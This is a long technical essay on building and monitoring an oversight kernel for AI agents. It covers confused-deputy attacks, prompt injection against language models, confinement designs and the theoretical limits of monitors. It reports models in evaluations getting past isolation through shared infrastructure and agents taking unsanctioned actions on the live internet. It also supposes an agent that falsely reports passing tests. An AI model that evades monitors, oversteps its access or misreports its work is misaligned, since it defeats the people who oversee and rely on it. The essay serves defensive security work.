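The basic take-grant model also does not cover authority that spreads through data, as when Alice sent Bob copies of a file he had no permission to read. Elkaduwe and colleagues mention an extension that covers these indirect, or "de facto", rights. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* used other extensions to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system and concluded that the model can find flaws in real systems.

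### The record on Android

Android phones provide evidence of how often this kind of protection fails in practice. An Android app needs a permission for each sensitive function, such as recording sound or sending text messages. On the versions researchers studied around 2011, the user approved these permissions when installing the app. Apps could also send each other messages, so an app without a permission could request the function from an app that had it.

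In a leak, as Harrison and colleagues define it, a new holder gains a right. A confused deputy instead uses a right it already holds on behalf of someone who lacks it. This doesn't change the access matrix, so a test for leaks can't detect it. Android researchers have used "leak" for both problems.

Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Permission Re-Delegation*, studied the confused-deputy form of capability leakage in 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. Of these apps, 320 (37%) had permissions and accepted requests from any other app through a part that could run in the background. This put them at risk but didn't prove that anyone could misuse them.

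Felt and colleagues looked for real flaws by tracing paths through the code of the core apps, from the points where requests arrive to the protected functions. They built working attacks on 15 vulnerabilities in 5 of the 16 apps. The Settings app, for example, switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when it received certain messages. These messages were meant to come from its own buttons, but any app could send them. The search probably missed some flaws, because the tool couldn't follow every kind of call.

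*Systematic Detection of Capability Leaks in Stock Android Smartphones* (Grace, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) looked for both forms in the preinstalled apps of eight phones from HTC, Motorola, Samsung and Google. It checked 13 powerful permissions. An app that had not been granted these permissions could still exploit 11 of them on at least one phone, and 8 on the worst phone. Depending on the phone, such an app could erase the user's data, send text messages or record conversations. Motorola and Google confirmed the flaws in their phones. HTC and Samsung responded slowly or not at all, but Grace and colleagues confirmed the flaws in theirs with a test app.

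The researchers called those 11 explicit leaks, in which a preinstalled app used its own permission on behalf of another app. They also found implicit leaks, in which an app itself received a permission it hadn't requested. Android let apps from the same developer share a user identity, and every app with that identity got all the permissions that any of them had requested. On one HTC phone, a messaging app had requested only messaging permissions but could dial numbers directly because it shared an identity with the phone's dialler.

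The phones are long out of date, so these counts are weak evidence about current ones. For an oversight kernel, the variation between phones with the same permission model matters more. Google's two phones each had one minor leak, while the HTC EVO 4G, with more than twice as many preinstalled apps, had eight explicit leaks. The number of apps doesn't fully explain the difference. A Motorola phone with slightly more apps than the HTC had only four explicit leaks, and the phones ran different versions of Android. But most of the flaws that Grace and colleagues describe in detail were in apps or features that manufacturers had added, and the researchers assumed that Android's own framework worked correctly.

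Their tool had two limitations that would matter more with an AI agent. It couldn't analyse code that an app loads while running, and it didn't cover permissions that apps define themselves. Suppose one app safely offers phone calls to a second app under a new permission, and the second app carelessly offers them to everyone. Any app can then make calls through the other two, and the tool has no entry for the permission involved. An agent that writes tools can produce new code and interfaces of this kind every day.

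### What it costs to stop rights from spreading

The simplest precaution is attenuation, which means passing on a weaker right than one's own. In *seL4*, Heiser explains that a program can derive a capability with the same or fewer rights from one it has, and pass that on. For example, the deploy service could give the agent a capability to deploy one approved build instead of a capability for the production key. But somebody has to work out in advance how much access each task requires. If the right is too weak, the work stops, and the easy fix is to grant a stronger one.

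Felt and colleagues built IPC Inspection, an automatic form of attenuation, into Android. When one app receives a message from another, the system reduces the receiver's permissions to those both apps have. To avoid disrupting the user's own work, the system normally starts a separate copy of the receiving app with the reduced permissions.

IPC Inspection blocked all the attacks Felt and colleagues had found, but it also interfered with legitimate cooperation between apps by requiring some of them to request more permissions. Beer Cloud, an app that identified beers, asked a separate barcode scanner to read their labels. Under IPC Inspection, Beer Cloud itself would have needed permission to use the camera. Another app would have needed four additional permissions to find out which songs the music player had played. In a random sample of 20 apps, 11 intentionally offered services to other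 apps, used such services or did both, so their developers might have had to change them.

The web shop would have a worse problem. The agent has no right to use the production key, so the deploy service would lose that right whenever it acted on the agent's request and could never deploy anything for the agent. The company would have to exempt the deploy service, the component whose misuse would do the most damage.

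Revocation means withdrawing a right after giving it. Miller and colleagues show how to do this even if the system can't cancel a capability directly. Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol for a limited time. She gives him a capability for a forwarder, a small program that relays his messages to Carol, and keeps a second capability that can switch the forwarder off. If Bob passes his capability to Ted, Ted also gets only the forwarder, so Alice can cut them both off at once. On seL4, if a supervisor built a subsystem from a memory capability, revoking that capability removes all of the subsystem's authority in one operation.

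Even with a single forwarder, if Carol replies to Bob with a capability for something else, Bob can keep that capability after Alice switches the forwarder off. A membrane prevents this by putting a forwarder around every capability that crosses it in either direction, and one switch turns them all off. This adds work to every message, and the membrane has to recognise every way a message can carry a capability.

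Revocation also can't undo what a program has already done or erase the data it has already read. If the production key is a string of characters and the helper has copied it, revoking the capability doesn't stop the helper from using the key, so the company has to change it. Revocation also depends on someone noticing the leak, and switching off a whole subsystem stops its useful work too.

Confinement prevents the spread in advance. In a capability system like the one Miller and colleagues describe, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice can already reach both of them. A transfer can therefore never connect two groups of components that were unconnected before. If no path leads from the agent's group to the production key, no tool the agent creates will get the key.

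A completely confined agent can't do anything for the shop, so the company has to open some channels. It can limit these channels to carrying data and not capabilities, which is compatible with seL4's authority confinement theorem. The agent could then send files to the test runner but couldn't give it new rights. Whenever a new tool needed access to something outside the agent's group, a component with wider authority would have to arrange that access.

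Sewell and colleagues describe such a component in a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different levels of secrecy. No information may pass between the networks. A large, untrusted Linux system does the routing. When the user changes networks, a small manager program shuts that system down, removes all its access, and starts a fresh copy with access to the other network. The manager can reach both networks, so it could pass information between them. The theorem doesn't cover the manager's actions, so the designers have to verify it separately. At the web shop, the component that connects new tools to the outside would need the same scrutiny and would become part of the trusted computing base.

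## Confused deputies: how a trusted component is led to misuse its own authority

A component with more authority than the programs around it can do damage without passing any of it on. Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that has to manage authority from several sources. A confused deputy is one that someone has manipulated into misusing its authority.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

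The term comes from a "nearly true" story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could name a file for the compiler's optional debugging output.

Tymshare's engineers also wanted to know which features of the programming language customers used. They made the compiler record this in a file called STAT, which was in SYSX too. To let the compiler write to STAT, they gave it a "home files license", which covered every file in the compiler's own directory.

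One of those files was BILL, which contained the billing information. A customer who had learned the file's name gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence. The debugging output then replaced the billing information.

None of the obvious repairs works. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could protect only BILL, but SYSX had other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added.

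Changing the operating system's rules was no better, because each change that let programs open more files created holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they included fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's diagnosis matters for any fixed core whose surroundings change. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written but became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler its licence. To notice this, the engineers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

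### Authority from two sources

The compiler had two sources of authority. It could write a customer's files while it ran for that customer, and it also had authority from its licence. It needed the customer's authority to write the debugging output and the licence to write the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one a write should use. It passed on a file name, and the operating system allowed the write if either source of authority covered that file.

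Debugging output should go only to files the customer may write, and statistics only to STAT, which the licence covers. For both, the operating system checked only that the customer could write to the file or that the licence covered it. The licence covered BILL, which the customer could not write to, so debugging output sent to BILL passed the check when it should have failed.

Tymshare first added a system call, "switch hats", that let a program choose between its two authorities. The compiler could now ask to open BILL on the customer's authority, and the operating system would refuse. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy found no obvious way to generalise the call.

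Capabilities solve the problem differently. The compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the customer supplies another for the debugging file. Each capability both identifies a file and grants the right to access it, so the compiler never has to look up a file or choose which authority to use. A customer who wanted to misdirect the output to BILL would need a capability for BILL, and anyone who had one could overwrite the file without the compiler's help.

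Miller and colleagues call this principle "no designation without authority". Tymshare's system did not enforce it, so a customer could name a file and the compiler would use its own authority to write to it. They use "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it, as the compiler did with its licence.

Hardy reports that capability systems were usually smaller than comparable access-list systems, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. A smaller size would be an advantage for a core that people have to check completely. Hardy was by then senior architect at Key Logic, which made the capability system KeyKOS, so his judgement is informed but not neutral.

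### A formal definition, and attacks that capabilities miss

Heiser argues in *seL4* that the kernel has no ambient authority and is "therefore not prone to confused deputy attacks". Mainstream operating systems use access control lists, and Heiser considers them inherently vulnerable to these attacks.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities do not prevent all confused deputy attacks. They designed a very small programming language in which every memory location has an owner and every piece of code runs with a fixed maximum authority. Each program has one place where the attacker can insert code. Under their version of capabilities, code can obtain the right to write to a location only if the access policy permits it to write there.

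Their definition of freedom from confused deputies concerns the locations the attacker wants to change. Let F(a, r) be the final content of location r when the attacker runs code a. A program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every a and every such r, at least one of these is true:

1. The attacker has no control over r: F(a, r) = F(b, r) for any other code b that the attacker could have run.
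2. The attacker could have done it alone: some code, running with only the attacker's authority, would also have left F(a, r) in r.

If an attacker can't influence what a deputy writes, there is no attack, and if the attacker could have written the same thing directly, they don't need the deputy. Neither condition holds for the original compiler, because what ends up in BILL depends on what the customer submits, and the customer couldn't have written it there directly. With capabilities, the customer can only pass the compiler a file that they already have permission to write, so they could have made the same change without the compiler.

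Capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack, as a one-line program shows. Suppose a deputy copies the content of file A into file B, and the attacker may write to A but not to B. Whether the attacker puts 41 or 42 in A, the same value ends up in B. The attacker controls B's content and could not have written to B directly, so both conditions fail. Yet the attacker never named B or held a capability for it. The deputy used its own capability to write to the intended file, but the attacker chose what it wrote.

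Rajani and colleagues call this implicit designation, unlike the explicit designation in Hardy's story. They compare it to an attack in which a web server passes a visitor's text to a database that the visitor can't reach. They give two other examples. In one, the attacker sets a yes-or-no value that determines which of two numbers the deputy writes. In the other, the deputy finds a powerful capability already stored in memory and uses it to write content the attacker supplied.

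Rajani and colleagues did find conditions under which capabilities are enough to prevent confused deputy attacks. Code with more authority than the attacker may not contain a capability for a location that the attacker wants to change but can't write to, unless the designers have deliberately exempted that code. No such capability may be stored in memory at the start either. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Hardy's repaired compiler breaks the restrictions if STAT counts as a file worth attacking, because part of the repair is to give the compiler a capability for STAT.

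### How far the two claims agree

Heiser's one-sentence claim is too broad, but the argument behind it is sound. The seL4 whitepaper explains the argument in more detail, using the example of a compiler that also writes to a system log. It concludes that a user can't trick the compiler into writing to a file the user can't access. If this means that the user can't choose such a file as the output file, it is correct, and the theorem of Rajani and colleagues supports it. But the user still influences the log through what the compiler records about each job.

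A deputy that copies bad data because it is careless about its input still counts as confused under the definition that Miller and colleagues give, which covers any manipulation that makes a deputy use its authority inappropriately. They think removing ambient authority makes it possible to write deputies that nobody can confuse, but doesn't guarantee it. The programmer still has to keep track of what each authority is for.

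*Type-Confusion Security* (2026) proves that all programs that pass its checks are free of confused-deputy attacks, but it defines such an attack as a call to a trusted function from a context less trusted than the function's declaration allows. The proof therefore doesn't rule out harmful requests from contexts that the declaration does allow.

The useful part of Heiser's claim for an oversight kernel is that capabilities remove one large class of attack without anyone having to inspect the deputies. For the remaining attacks, someone still has to examine what each deputy does with the data it receives.

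### Tracking where data came from

Rajani and colleagues also proved that full provenance tracking prevents every attack covered by their definition, apart from deliberate exceptions. Each value carries a label recording the least trusted source that influenced it. Before the deputy writes a value to a location, the system compares the value's label with the location's owner. In the one-line program, the number read from A carries the attacker's label, so the system stops the deputy from writing it to B.

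An attacker can influence what the deputy writes through branches as well as through copying. If the deputy's code branches on a value that the attacker set, the system applies the attacker's label to everything the deputy writes inside that branch, even constants from the deputy's own code.

| What the attacker controls | Access lists prevent it | Capabilities prevent it | Full provenance tracking prevents it |
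|---|---|---|---|
| Which location the deputy writes to | No | Yes | Yes |
| The value the deputy writes | No | No | Yes |
| A choice between two values in the deputy's code | No | No | Yes |
| A value written with a capability already in memory | No | No | Yes |

This protection adds extra work while the program runs, and it sometimes stops harmless programs. Rajani and colleagues give an example of a program that the system halts because a less trusted location influences a more trusted one, even though no attacker is involved. Their model covers only writing, so it doesn't address a deputy that someone tricks into revealing a secret.

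A more basic difficulty is that callers often should have some influence. If the compiler charges by the size of the source file, a customer who submits a longer program changes the bill. Rajani and colleagues therefore let designers mark parts of a program as "endorsed", meaning that the deputy intends to act on the caller's data there. Their definition excludes endorsed parts, so the theorem gives no assurance about them. People have to check by other means that those parts let callers do only what they should.

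Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, runs into the same difficulty from another direction. Gallo's rule is that an effect may use only the authority carried by the request that caused it. If two earlier events p and q together cause an event e, then e gets only the authority that both of them carry:

C(e) ⊆ C(p) ∩ C(q)

A deputy therefore can't use its own extra rights for a caller who lacks them. The proof assumes that the system records every cause and checks every protected effect. It also excludes any step designers have marked as an authorised combination of rights. The web shop's deploy service would need such an exception, as it would under IPC Inspection.

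Both theorems therefore exempt the step that makes a deputy useful. Designs such as CaMeL and FIDES apply provenance tracking to AI agents, but someone still has to decide which influences are acceptable.

### Language models as deputies

An agent usually has more authority than some of the people whose words it reads. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the simplest case. The agent is a confused deputy if it accesses a resource for a user when the agent is permitted to access that resource but the user is not. For example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent looks them up with its own access.

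That employee is at least a known user making an open request. In prompt injection, the instruction is in the data the model reads, and its author may have no account on the system. For example, a job applicant could hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes the best-known argument that this problem will persist. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem in which a website builds a database command that includes text typed by a visitor, and the database executes part of that text. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data apart so that the database never treats the data as a command.

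According to David C, a language model does not separate the developer's instructions from outside text. It receives both as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to prioritize instructions, mark the outside text as data or try to detect attacks. But these are all attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make, so there may never be a complete fix. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack.

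This is more serious than a bug in a compiler because Hardy's remedy depends on fixed code. The capability version of the compiler always uses the customer's capability for the debugging output and its own for the statistics. A harness can also give a model separate capabilities for separate purposes. But if the model chooses which one to use, it does so after reading the attacker's text, which can influence the choice.

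#### How often models are confused

Models differ widely in how often they fall for such attacks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models in which injected text presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The twelve low-cost models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the fifteen flagship models in 19%. One flagship model never attempted it. The tests ran in a sandbox, so they measured attempts rather than breaches, and stronger models have come out since.

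The results suggest that models can learn much of the distinction that isn't built into them. They don't refute the NCSC argument, because that argument is about guarantees. As Anderson argued of tiger teams, failed attacks don't prove that a system is secure. A shop might accept a small failure rate when the agent drafts product descriptions, but not when the agent can replace the live site.

The software around the model often doesn't make up for its mistakes. Mellafe Zuvic examined three public toolkits for building agents and found that all of them control which tools a model may call, but by default none has a fixed rule that checks the values in each call, such as the account receiving a payment. A developer who relies on the defaults in effect leaves the choice of those values to the model.

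*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes two records that a better check would need. One shows who passed authority to whom, and the other shows where information came from and where it can go. An email inbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and the messages in it may contain instructions. A monitor that uses only the first record can confirm that the agent is allowed to send a message, but can't detect that a stranger's email prompted it.

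#### What capabilities do for agents

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies capabilities directly to agents. Its monitor gives each agent a capability that lists the purpose of its task, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform and the places it may send results. An agent can pass on a narrower capability but not a wider one. The monitor sits outside the model, so its decisions don't depend on whether the model has been fooled.

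The monitor allowed three leaks in 26 attacks, many of which stayed within the agents' authority. All three leaks were in code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. The agent was authorized to post there, and the attacker influenced only what it posted. This resembles the one-line program that copies A into B, except that the attacker gets a secret out instead of putting a value in.

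Tran-Truong and colleagues proved that no monitor of this type can prevent such leaks. A monitor that ignores the content and size of a message can't distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret, so if it permits the first, it also permits the second. They also tested a monitor that searched outgoing messages for the secret. It stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

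How well capabilities protect a system also depends on how carefully people assign them. With the narrowest workable set of rights, no attacks succeeded. When the researchers added one external destination for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor had not changed.

#### The official advice

David C advises designers to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model. They should ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools, and then limit those tools with ordinary, deterministic software. They should log tool calls, because an attacker usually needs several attempts and the failed ones may give an early warning. They should distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

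David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is close to Gallo's rule and has the same drawback. If the web shop's agent reads a customer's review, it can no longer deploy anything in that session, because customers aren't allowed to deploy. The company could have a second agent read the reviews and send the first one a summary, but the summary may still contain the customer's instruction, so the restriction would have to apply to any agent that reads the summary too.

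The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, includes a confused-deputy scenario, according to TechInformed. In August 2026 the NCSC issued interim advice on agents after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had approved. The advice is to decide first how much autonomy a system needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Limiting autonomy reduces the harm a deputy can do, but the deputy still needs some authority of its own to do its job.

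### The deploy service

At the web shop, the deploy service could also be a deputy. On the first day, the agent sent it a build with a human's signed approval. The service requested permission from the core to use the production key. The core checked that the request came from the deploy service and included a valid approval, and the service put the approved build live.

Later, somebody changes the service so that it reads the build name from a file in the agent's workspace. Suppose a human has approved build 41, but the file names build 42. The service presents the approval for build 41, and the core lets it use the key. The service then reads the file and deploys build 42.

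Everything the core checked was in order. The agent wrote only in its workspace, only the deploy service used the production key, and the request came from a permitted component with a signed approval that named a build.

The deploy service is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It has authority from the human, which covers build 41, and a standing right to use the production key, which covers any build. It is meant to act on the human's authority, but nothing ties its use of the key to the approved build. The wrong name may have got into the file through an ordinary bug, or because the agent followed an instruction in a customer's message. In the second case the agent is a confused deputy too, and the customer has influenced the live site without any right to do so.

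Requiring a capability to use the production key wouldn't help, because the component that should have that capability already does. Provenance tracking would show that the file came from the agent's workspace, but every build comes from there. The company would have to endorse some path from the workspace to the live site and ensure that it carries only approved builds.

Hardy's principle suggests a better repair. The approval could include a capability for the exact contents of one build, and the service would deploy only what it received this way. The human's choice of build and permission to deploy it would then arrive together. But as long as the service has the key, only its own code enforces this restriction. To enforce it from outside the service, the core would have to deploy the build itself, which would make the core larger and harder to verify.

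The seL4 whitepaper notes that a deputy with ambient authority becomes part of the trusted computing base, because everyone depends on it to judge which requests are valid. The same is true of any service that has rights its callers lack and lets them influence how it uses those rights. The agent's helper tool isn't such a service while it has only the agent's own rights. If the company later allows the tool to restart the live site, the tool becomes a deputy, and someone has to check every file, message and setting through which the agent can influence it.

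## What the kernel can observe: unmonitored paths and the meaning of permitted actions

The third condition for a meaningful kernel is that every consequential action passes through it. This can stop being true after the company installs the kernel, because a new tool, network route or shared service may let the agent act without going through it. Even an action that passes through the kernel may no longer do what it did when someone wrote the rule that permits it.

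### How new paths appear

Suppose the web shop's core checks every tool call the agent makes. On the first day, the agent can only edit a file, run the tests or ask for a deployment. Then the agent writes its helper tool. When the agent starts the tool, the core receives a single request to run a script, with no information about the files the script opens or the connections it makes.

*Kairos* treats this as a general weakness of defences built into the harness. They cover only the tools the agent declares, not the scripts it writes and runs, so complete mediation depends on how the agent is set up. Their guarantees also have to be re-established whenever the agent software changes.

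Blocking known paths one at a time works badly too. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a web-browsing agent off Hacker News by blocking direct navigation to the site. The agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. So many sequences of clicks lead to the same page that nobody can list them all.

An unmonitored path through a shared service is harder to notice because the agent has a legitimate reason to use the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in internal evaluations used shared infrastructure to get past their isolation from the internet.

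### Confining the whole agent

The alternative to listing actions is to put the whole agent inside a boundary with very few exits and to check the exits. *Kairos* does this with a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent's tools, its memory and every process it starts are inside. Three channels lead out:

- The file channel leads to the user's working directory.
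- The network channel leads to other computers.
- The control channel brings in the user's task and returns the answer.

A tool call, a shell command and a script all produce the same kinds of event at these channels, so the monitor doesn't need a list of the agent's tools.

The agent never writes directly to the real working directory. It works on a layered view in which the real files are read-only and a separate layer collects the changes. A firewall rule sends all outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, so that the monitor can read each request. This arrangement gives three guarantees:

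1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

The guarantees, like those of seL4's correctness proof, hold however the agent behaves. The monitor doesn't check changes to the agent's installed tools, because new versions of the tools can affect the outside world only through the same three channels.

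The guarantees in *Kairos* assume that there are no unmonitored channels, that the host and the monitor work correctly, and that the model provider doesn't collude with an attacker. The paper also leaves out virtual machine escapes and covert channels, such as the timing signals that seL4's proofs don't cover.

Later changes can break these assumptions. An administrator who connects a second shared folder to the virtual machine creates a fourth channel. Changes at the model provider are a less obvious risk. The monitor logs the agent's traffic to the provider but always lets it through, because the agent can't work without its model. If the provider began using its own servers to fetch web pages at the agent's request, those fetches wouldn't cross the boundary. Running the model inside the virtual machine would remove this dependence on the provider.

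The boundary also covers only the agent's own effects. When the agent sends a build to the deploy service, the request goes through the monitor, but whatever the service does next happens outside the boundary. Confinement therefore gives the company less to check, but it still has to check which services the agent can reach and what each one does with the data it receives.

### Deciding what may leave

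A boundary determines where the monitor can stop an effect but not which effects it should stop. Harmless work and the first step of an attack often look alike. In an example from *Kairos*, an agent setting up a code project finds an online guide with instructions to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone commits a change to the code. Many projects use hooks, so blocking them all would disrupt ordinary work, but allowing this one could set up an attack.

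The monitor can therefore release an effect, refuse it, or defer the decision. It holds the hook in the layer of provisional changes and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its work, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. The monitor refuses the request, and the hook never reaches the real project.

A written policy makes most of the decisions. It refuses anything an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a command, came from trusted sources and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It defers everything else to an "oracle", which is another language model by default but can be a human. The oracle can release only what the policy has deferred, so it can't override a refusal.

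On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with 629 attack cases, this design reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, about as many as the 82.7% it completed with no defence. A strict version that refused everything the policy couldn't approve was about as secure but completed only 42.7%. On a second benchmark of open-ended tasks, the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks while under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent, because later steps often needed an effect that the monitor was still holding. The checks take about 1.9 milliseconds for each file operation and 1.2 for each network request.

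When an attacker could rewrite each attack over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. This attacker learned only whether an attack had worked, so an attacker who could study the oracle would probably do better.

These benchmarks did not test the boundary, because they simulate tools inside a single program and there was nothing to confine. An adapter turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor and included the tool's name and arguments, which a real boundary wouldn't supply. The percentages therefore measure how well the policy and the oracle choose when they have more information than normal. The case for confinement depends on the design argument and its assumptions. The policy recognises trusted values by comparing text, so an agent that deliberately disguised data could defeat it, leaving confinement as the only protection.

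Confinement alone can leave a lot of room for harm. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public software project. They used access they already had to do things nobody had asked them to do, without having to escape the sandbox.

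### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Some rules are impossible for any monitor of this kind to enforce, however well they are written. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) sets out the limits for mechanisms that watch a system's steps and halt it before it breaks a rule, which include reference monitors, firewalls and security kernels.

Call one complete history of a system's steps a run, and let S be the set of all runs the system could produce. A policy R is a yes-or-no test on S. But a monitor watches only the run in progress and can't compare it with other runs that might have happened. It can therefore enforce R only if there is a test r for single runs such that

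R(S) holds if and only if r(σ) holds for every run σ in S.

Two further requirements apply to r. First, if r rejects a partial run, it must also reject every continuation, because the system might stop at that point, before a later step could correct the problem. Second, if r rejects a run, it must already reject some finite beginning of it, because otherwise there would be no point at which the monitor could act. Policies that satisfy all three requirements are safety properties, which require that some definite bad thing never happens.

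Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce it with two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" at the first read. From then on, it halts the system at any attempt to send. The web shop's three rules are also safety properties, since each violation is a particular event, such as a write outside the workspace. If the company adds a second monitor with its own rule, the system obeys both, because ruling out more runs never violates a safety property.

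"Every customer can eventually reach the shop" is not a safety property, because however long an outage has lasted, it might still end. Adding a deadline, as in "the shop is never offline for more than 60 seconds", makes it a safety property. The kernel still can't enforce it, because it enforces rules by blocking the next step, and it can't block the passage of time.

#### Why information flow is out of reach

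Rules about who can learn what fail the first requirement. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and publishes another bit. The published bit reveals nothing about the secret if all four combinations are equally likely, but reveals it completely if the two bits always match.

| Secret bit | Published bit | Possible in the safe program | Possible in the leaky program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
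| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Every run of the leaky program is also a possible run of the safe one, so a test that accepts all the safe program's runs also accepts all the leaky program's. The leaky program leaks because it lacks some of the safe program's runs, and an observer can't detect that from a single run.

Monitors meant to prevent information leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule instead. For example, the rule against sending after reading also blocks messages unrelated to the file. Schneider warns that such substitutes can have serious drawbacks.

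The theorem doesn't apply to tools that analyse a program's code before it runs, because the code contains information about all possible runs. But Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, since it effectively writes many programs as it works. A monitor that can hold an effect and release it later can enforce more policies than one that can only halt the system, but it still judges one run at a time.

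#### "Do not mislead the reviewer"

A human at the web shop reads a report from the agent before approving a deployment, and the company might want the kernel to enforce the rule "do not mislead the reviewer". Suppose the agent writes "all tests passed" whatever the results are. When the tests do pass, its report is identical to an honest agent's. Whether the report is informative depends on what the agent would have written if the tests had failed, which the kernel cannot observe in a run where they passed.

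Whether an agent misleads someone depends partly on what that person comes to believe, which the kernel can't observe through the channels it monitors. An agent can create a false belief with true statements, for example by leaving out the one change that matters.

The core can enforce narrower substitutes. It could refuse to forward a report unless the test runner's log is attached, or block any report of a pass when the log records a failure. Both rules are safety properties and would catch some lies, but they would miss omissions and depend on the log accurately recording what the test runner did.

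### The semantic gap

Even when a rule is enforceable, the monitor has to recognise the events the rule mentions. The rule against sending after reading works only if the definition of "send" covers every way the system can send a message, and Schneider notes that some of these may be deep inside the system. Whoever writes the definition therefore needs detailed knowledge of the system, which goes out of date as the system changes.

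Engineers met this problem when they tried to monitor operating systems from outside. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines, and the operating system inside each one is called the guest. The hypervisor is an attractive place for a monitor because malicious software in the guest can't easily switch the monitor off, and because the hypervisor has less code than the guest. Jain, Baig and colleagues counted half a million lines of code in the hypervisor Xen and 12 million in Linux in *SoK*, their 2014 survey of this work.

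However, security rules usually concern files and running programs, while a hypervisor can directly access only the contents of memory and the state of the processor. This mismatch is called the semantic gap. To list the programs running in a guest, for instance, the monitor has to find the right region of memory and decode the raw bytes according to how that version of the guest arranges its records.

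An ordinary update to the guest can cause a monitor to misread it, even if the monitor's own code hasn't changed. Jain and colleagues report that a new version of Linux appeared every two to three months, with fixes to older versions as often as every few weeks. Any of these updates, or a different compiler, could rearrange the records the monitor reads. Experts had to revise hand-written monitoring tools each time, and they couldn't keep up.

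Jain and colleagues call this part of the problem the weak semantic gap. Researchers largely solved it with tools that work out the layout automatically, from the guest's source code or from a clean copy of the guest. The strong semantic gap, which Jain and colleagues considered unsolved, concerns a guest that deliberately misleads the monitor. For example, Linux keeps one list of programs for display and a separate structure for deciding which program runs next. Malicious code can remove itself from the list but stay in the other structure, so it keeps running and a monitor that reads the list doesn't find it.

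The tools in the survey also rely on the guest's core code staying the same after the monitor is built. Hypervisors can enforce this by allowing only approved code to run in the guest's kernel. The web shop could freeze some of its software in the same way, but it uses the agent to change the rest.

### Choosing the level at which to enforce

A monitor close to the hardware covers more paths but has less information about what each event means. Older systems have intermediate layers that are well suited to monitoring. Android, for example, checks permissions where apps call protected services such as the camera, and each call there has a clear meaning. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents lack stable layers of this kind. A model turns a request in ordinary language directly into tool calls or mouse clicks, so its decision is hard to separate from the resulting action. Rules about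 clicks break easily, and a monitor may be unable to check rules about intentions. Complete mediation therefore depends on finding or building a level where events have a reliable meaning.

For browser agents, Meng and colleagues apply rules to the requests that the browser sends to websites. A rule that allows clicks at one point on the screen is useless, because the same point may open a message on one page and delete it on another. A click generally changes something on a website by causing a request, though, and the request has a definite meaning. On the code-hosting site GitLab, for example, one request adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button triggered it.

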